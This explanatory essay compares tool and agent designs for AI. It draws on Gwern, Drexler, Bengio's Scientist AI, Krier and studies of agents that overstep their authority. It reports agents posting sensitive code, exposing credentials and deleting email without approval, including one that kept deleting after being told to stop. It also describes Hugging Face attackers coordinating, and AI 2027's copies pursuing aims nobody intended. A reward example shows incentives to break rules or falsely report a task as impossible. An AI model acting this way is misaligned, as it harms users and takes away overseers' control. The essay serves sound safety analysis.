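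The human check may also stop helping much. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Gwern writes that as the engines improved, human errors, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. But he also mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost about $440 million in 2012 when its automated orders went wrong, before anyone could stop them.

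His second argument is that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster. A system that chooses which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run can learn more from the same effort. Suppose one of 1,000 successive changes to a program introduced a fault. A tester who must choose all the tests in advance has to test 999 versions to be sure of finding it. A tester who chooses each test after seeing the last result can halve the number of suspect changes with each test, and so needs only ten tests.

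Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can match any tool by only communicating and taking no other action. He adds that the agent must have learned when not to act.

However, "agent" has a very broad meaning in the argument about learning. The tester who halves the range chooses only what to examine, and software can make such choices without any authority over the outside world. A system could choose its own data and computation, then give its conclusion to a person and stop. So the argument is a reason for developers to let machines direct their own thinking, which is a smaller step than letting them spend money or delete files.

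### What companies have sold since 2024

The economic argument has held up well. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code, which edits and runs programs itself, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Customers could already get code from a chatbot and paste it in themselves, but many evidently preferred to pay for a product that inserts the code, runs the tests and fixes what breaks.

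These sales don't show that customers want to give up all control. Coding agents come with limits on which folders they may change, and a programmer can read the code before using it. Programming also suits agents unusually well, since tests catch many mistakes and earlier versions are easy to restore. A hospital that let an agent prescribe drugs would have neither advantage.

The reasoning models sold since late 2024 support part of the argument about learning. They decide how long to work on a problem and when to abandon an approach, and o1-preview's success with the renamed blocks showed how much that can help. But o1-preview only wrote out a plan, as a tool would. Gwern's claim about choosing experiments has less support, since the agents that Epoch AI asked to invent a training method got only 15% of the improvement that people had achieved.

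### Drexler's services

The choice between a tool and an agent may matter less if no single system does everything. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) criticised the habit of modelling advanced AI on an idealised human decision maker. His alternative is "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a particular job with limited time and resources. One of these jobs is developing new services. Together, the systems could eventually do any task, and improve quickly, without including an agent that tries to become more intelligent.

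In a 2018 talk on the idea, Drexler gave the example of a superhuman translator. To translate a chemistry book well, it would need to know chemistry, history and a lot about human motives, but it would still only turn one text into another. Some services, such as self-driving cars, would be agents, but each would have a limited task and a goal that ends when the task does.

He expected people to keep the largest decisions because they would want to. A general planning a campaign might ask an AI planner for several strategies that trade off damage to enemy forces, civilian deaths and international opinion. Strategy unfolds slowly enough for the general to choose among them, and generals don't like giving up power. The planner could also consult a separate system that predicts what people would think of each proposed action. In this arrangement, the top-level system is a tool in Karnofsky's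 sense, and agents below it do the work that has to happen quickly.

When an audience member asked whether a system that could learn and do everything would be more competitive, Drexler said he didn't think the idea was coherent. He couldn't see what reward would train one system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis. Developers have since partly solved this by training a single language model on an enormous mixture of subjects, each scored in its own way, and they sell it for thousands of purposes.

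Each job can still have limits, as Drexler wanted. But if the same model does all the jobs, a bad tendency in its parameters will affect all of them. Giving AIs separate tasks also doesn't guarantee that they will have separate aims. The agents that attacked Hugging Face each had their own problem to solve, yet hundreds cooperated once they could exchange messages. A system of separate services would need firm limits on what the AIs can share, as well as on what each one does.

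Drexler accepted that the dangerous alternative was possible. He said that a reinforcement learner set loose on the internet to maximise money, with no checks, could lead to "some nasty scenarios". He was more worried about what people would do with very capable services. A good strategic planner, for example, would help an aggressor as much as anyone else.

### A scientist that doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants the most capable system itself to have no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", which they would train to explain events and estimate their probability. It would have a world model that produces theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions.

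The second part is meant to take account of every plausible theory, not just the best one. Suppose someone asks whether a new pesticide will poison a river. One theory, with a probability of 60%, puts the risk at 1%. Another, with a probability of 40%, puts it at 30%. The combined risk is

0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 12.6%

A system that used only the theory it rated most probable would report 1%. The same calculation could serve as a guardrail for ordinary agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was too high.

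Bengio and colleagues also argue that probabilities are enough to design experiments, so science wouldn't need agents trained by reinforcement learning. A standard method is to choose the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty the most. If four theories are equally likely, an experiment that separates two of them from the other two provides one bit of information, while one that can only confirm or rule out a single theory provides about 0.8 bits on average. The system would recommend the first experiment, and a person could run it. This answers much of Gwern's argument about learning, but not his argument about speed.

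A scaffold could still turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the action most likely to produce some result and then carrying out that action. If programmers can separate calculating from acting, as in Karnofsky's distinction, they can also combine them. The design can prevent its makers from creating an agent by accident, but someone else could still build one around it.

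Its predictions could also affect the world. Suppose developers score its public forecasts by squared error, and a bank has a 50% chance of failing. An honest forecast of 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25. If a forecast of 90% would frighten depositors so badly that the bank's chance of failing rose to 95%, the expected squared error would fall to 0.95 × 0.1² + 0.05 × 0.9² = 0.05. Training that rewarded such forecasts would favour a system that made its predictions come true, even though nobody had asked it to act. Developers could avoid this by scoring the system only on events that its forecasts couldn't have influenced.

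In 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the approach. The approach faces the economic pressure that Gwern described, because a customer who wants a program repaired won't be satisfied with the probability that a repair would work. The guardrail is easier to sell, since it lets companies keep their agents.

### One entity or many

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, wrote in a September 2025 post that "agents can still be tools" (reproduced by the blog New Savanna, 2025). He expects general intelligence to take the form of many different models spread across an ecosystem. He thinks much of the debate starts from the wrong picture, in which future AI is a separate species with its own goals that humans must learn to live with. He considers this possible but no longer obvious.

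His reasons are largely economic. In a later post, also on New Savanna, he credited Drexler with anticipating much of this and predicted a variety of specialised systems and products, because they make commercial sense. He thinks people who worry about safety look for human-like intent when they should look at incentives.

The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, starts from a very different picture, in which a leading company's researchers are increasingly copies of a single model. Hundreds of thousands of these copies come to share aims that the company didn't intend, and they try to make their successor serve those aims. In the scenario, the company's economic incentives produce this unified agent, because the fastest way to automate research is to run as many copies of the best model as possible.

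Krier is right that products have multiplied, but a large share of them run on models from a few companies, so they can vary much less than they appear to. Real variety would not make them safe either. Krier, Nenad Tomašev and three coauthors argue that general ability may first appear in groups of agents with complementary skills (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued*, 2025). They call for safeguards designed for such groups, because most safety research has focused on individual systems.

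If the danger is a single model with aims of its own, developers can look for those aims and retrain the model. A danger that comes from how thousands of agents interact would need a different kind of correction, because each agent might pass every test alone and nobody would have the authority to switch off the whole group.

### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent doesn't need any aims of its own to take a decision away from the person it works for. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens, using 286 tasks expanded from 44 real cases of agents overstepping. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions the user hadn't authorised. In one task, an agent could read a programming forum to diagnose an error. It found the right answer, but it also used the user's account to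 post a reply containing sensitive code.

The study ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three scaffolds, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and scaffold, and agents in combinations that finished more tasks did not exceed their authority any less often.

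| Runs compared | Exceeded authority |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Malicious instructions planted in the task | 17.6% |
| Ordinary pressures in the task | 23.5% |
| Agent asked the user something before finishing | 14.0% |
| Agent did not ask | 21.6% |

The overall rate doesn't mean that agents overstep in a fifth of everyday work. The tasks came from known failures, and the researchers deliberately left the unauthorised action possible, where a real product might have blocked it. But they counted only the actions on their lists, so they could have missed others.

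Agents did better when they consulted the user, which they did in only about a third of runs. Asking may not fully explain the difference, since an agent might ask more often when a boundary is easy to see. The simulated user also answered at once and always refused to extend the agent's authority. A real user might be asleep, or might approve the twentieth request without reading it, which is the drawback Gwern described.

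Telling an AI agent what it is allowed to do can greatly reduce overstepping. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested Claude Code on harmless requests. It never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it did so in 17.1% of the same scenarios when they removed that statement. *SNARE* (2026) found a rate of 19.51% across several coding agents and models, though its method searches for situations that bring out the behaviour. In one such situation, the user only wanted to move a database to a new format, and all four agents shown exposed the login details of a live system.

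Nothing in these results suggests that the agents had something to gain, since neither posting on a forum nor deleting a stranger's file benefits a model. The simpler explanation is that developers train agents to complete tasks, and users rarely specify the limits of those tasks. Gwern's proof assumed that an agent could learn when not to act, and today's agents have only partly learned this.

An accident in February 2026 showed that an AI agent can fail to follow even a clear instruction. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but in her much larger real inbox, the agent began deleting messages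 without her approval.

She told it to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to her computer, "like I was defusing a bomb". When she asked afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated the instruction.

This probably happened because the inbox was too big for the model to take in at once. The software condensed the conversation and apparently left out her instruction to wait. To an observer, the result looks like a machine resisting correction. The agent's later confession is weak evidence about its motives, since a model can produce an apology that fits the conversation without any record of why it acted.

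Yue relied only on an instruction to make the agent behave as Karnofsky's tool, and she gave it permission to delete her email. If it had been able to read her email but not change it, losing the instruction would have done no harm. Restricting access works even when the agent forgets or misunderstands what it was told. It is less useful when the job requires the dangerous permission, as it would if Yue had wanted the agent to clear her inbox overnight.

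### Microsoft's draft code

For agents that do need such powers, Microsoft has proposed making obedience part of the model's character. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

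The rule about failing addresses the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, where agents faced problems they couldn't solve and looked for a way round them. Training the rule into the parameters would also have an advantage over Yue's instruction, because condensing a conversation couldn't remove the rule. But the other things that training rewards could outweigh it.

Suppose an agent can finish a task only by breaking a rule. Training gives it a reward of 1 for finishing the task, 0.3 for honestly reporting that it can't finish within the rules, and 0 if the grader catches it breaking them. Breaking the rule earns more on average unless the grader catches more than 70% of violations. If developers raised the reward for an honest report to 0.8, the grader would need to catch only slightly more than 20%. But an agent with less than an 80% chance of finishing a task within the rules would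 then earn more by falsely claiming that the rules made it impossible, unless the grader could detect the false claim.
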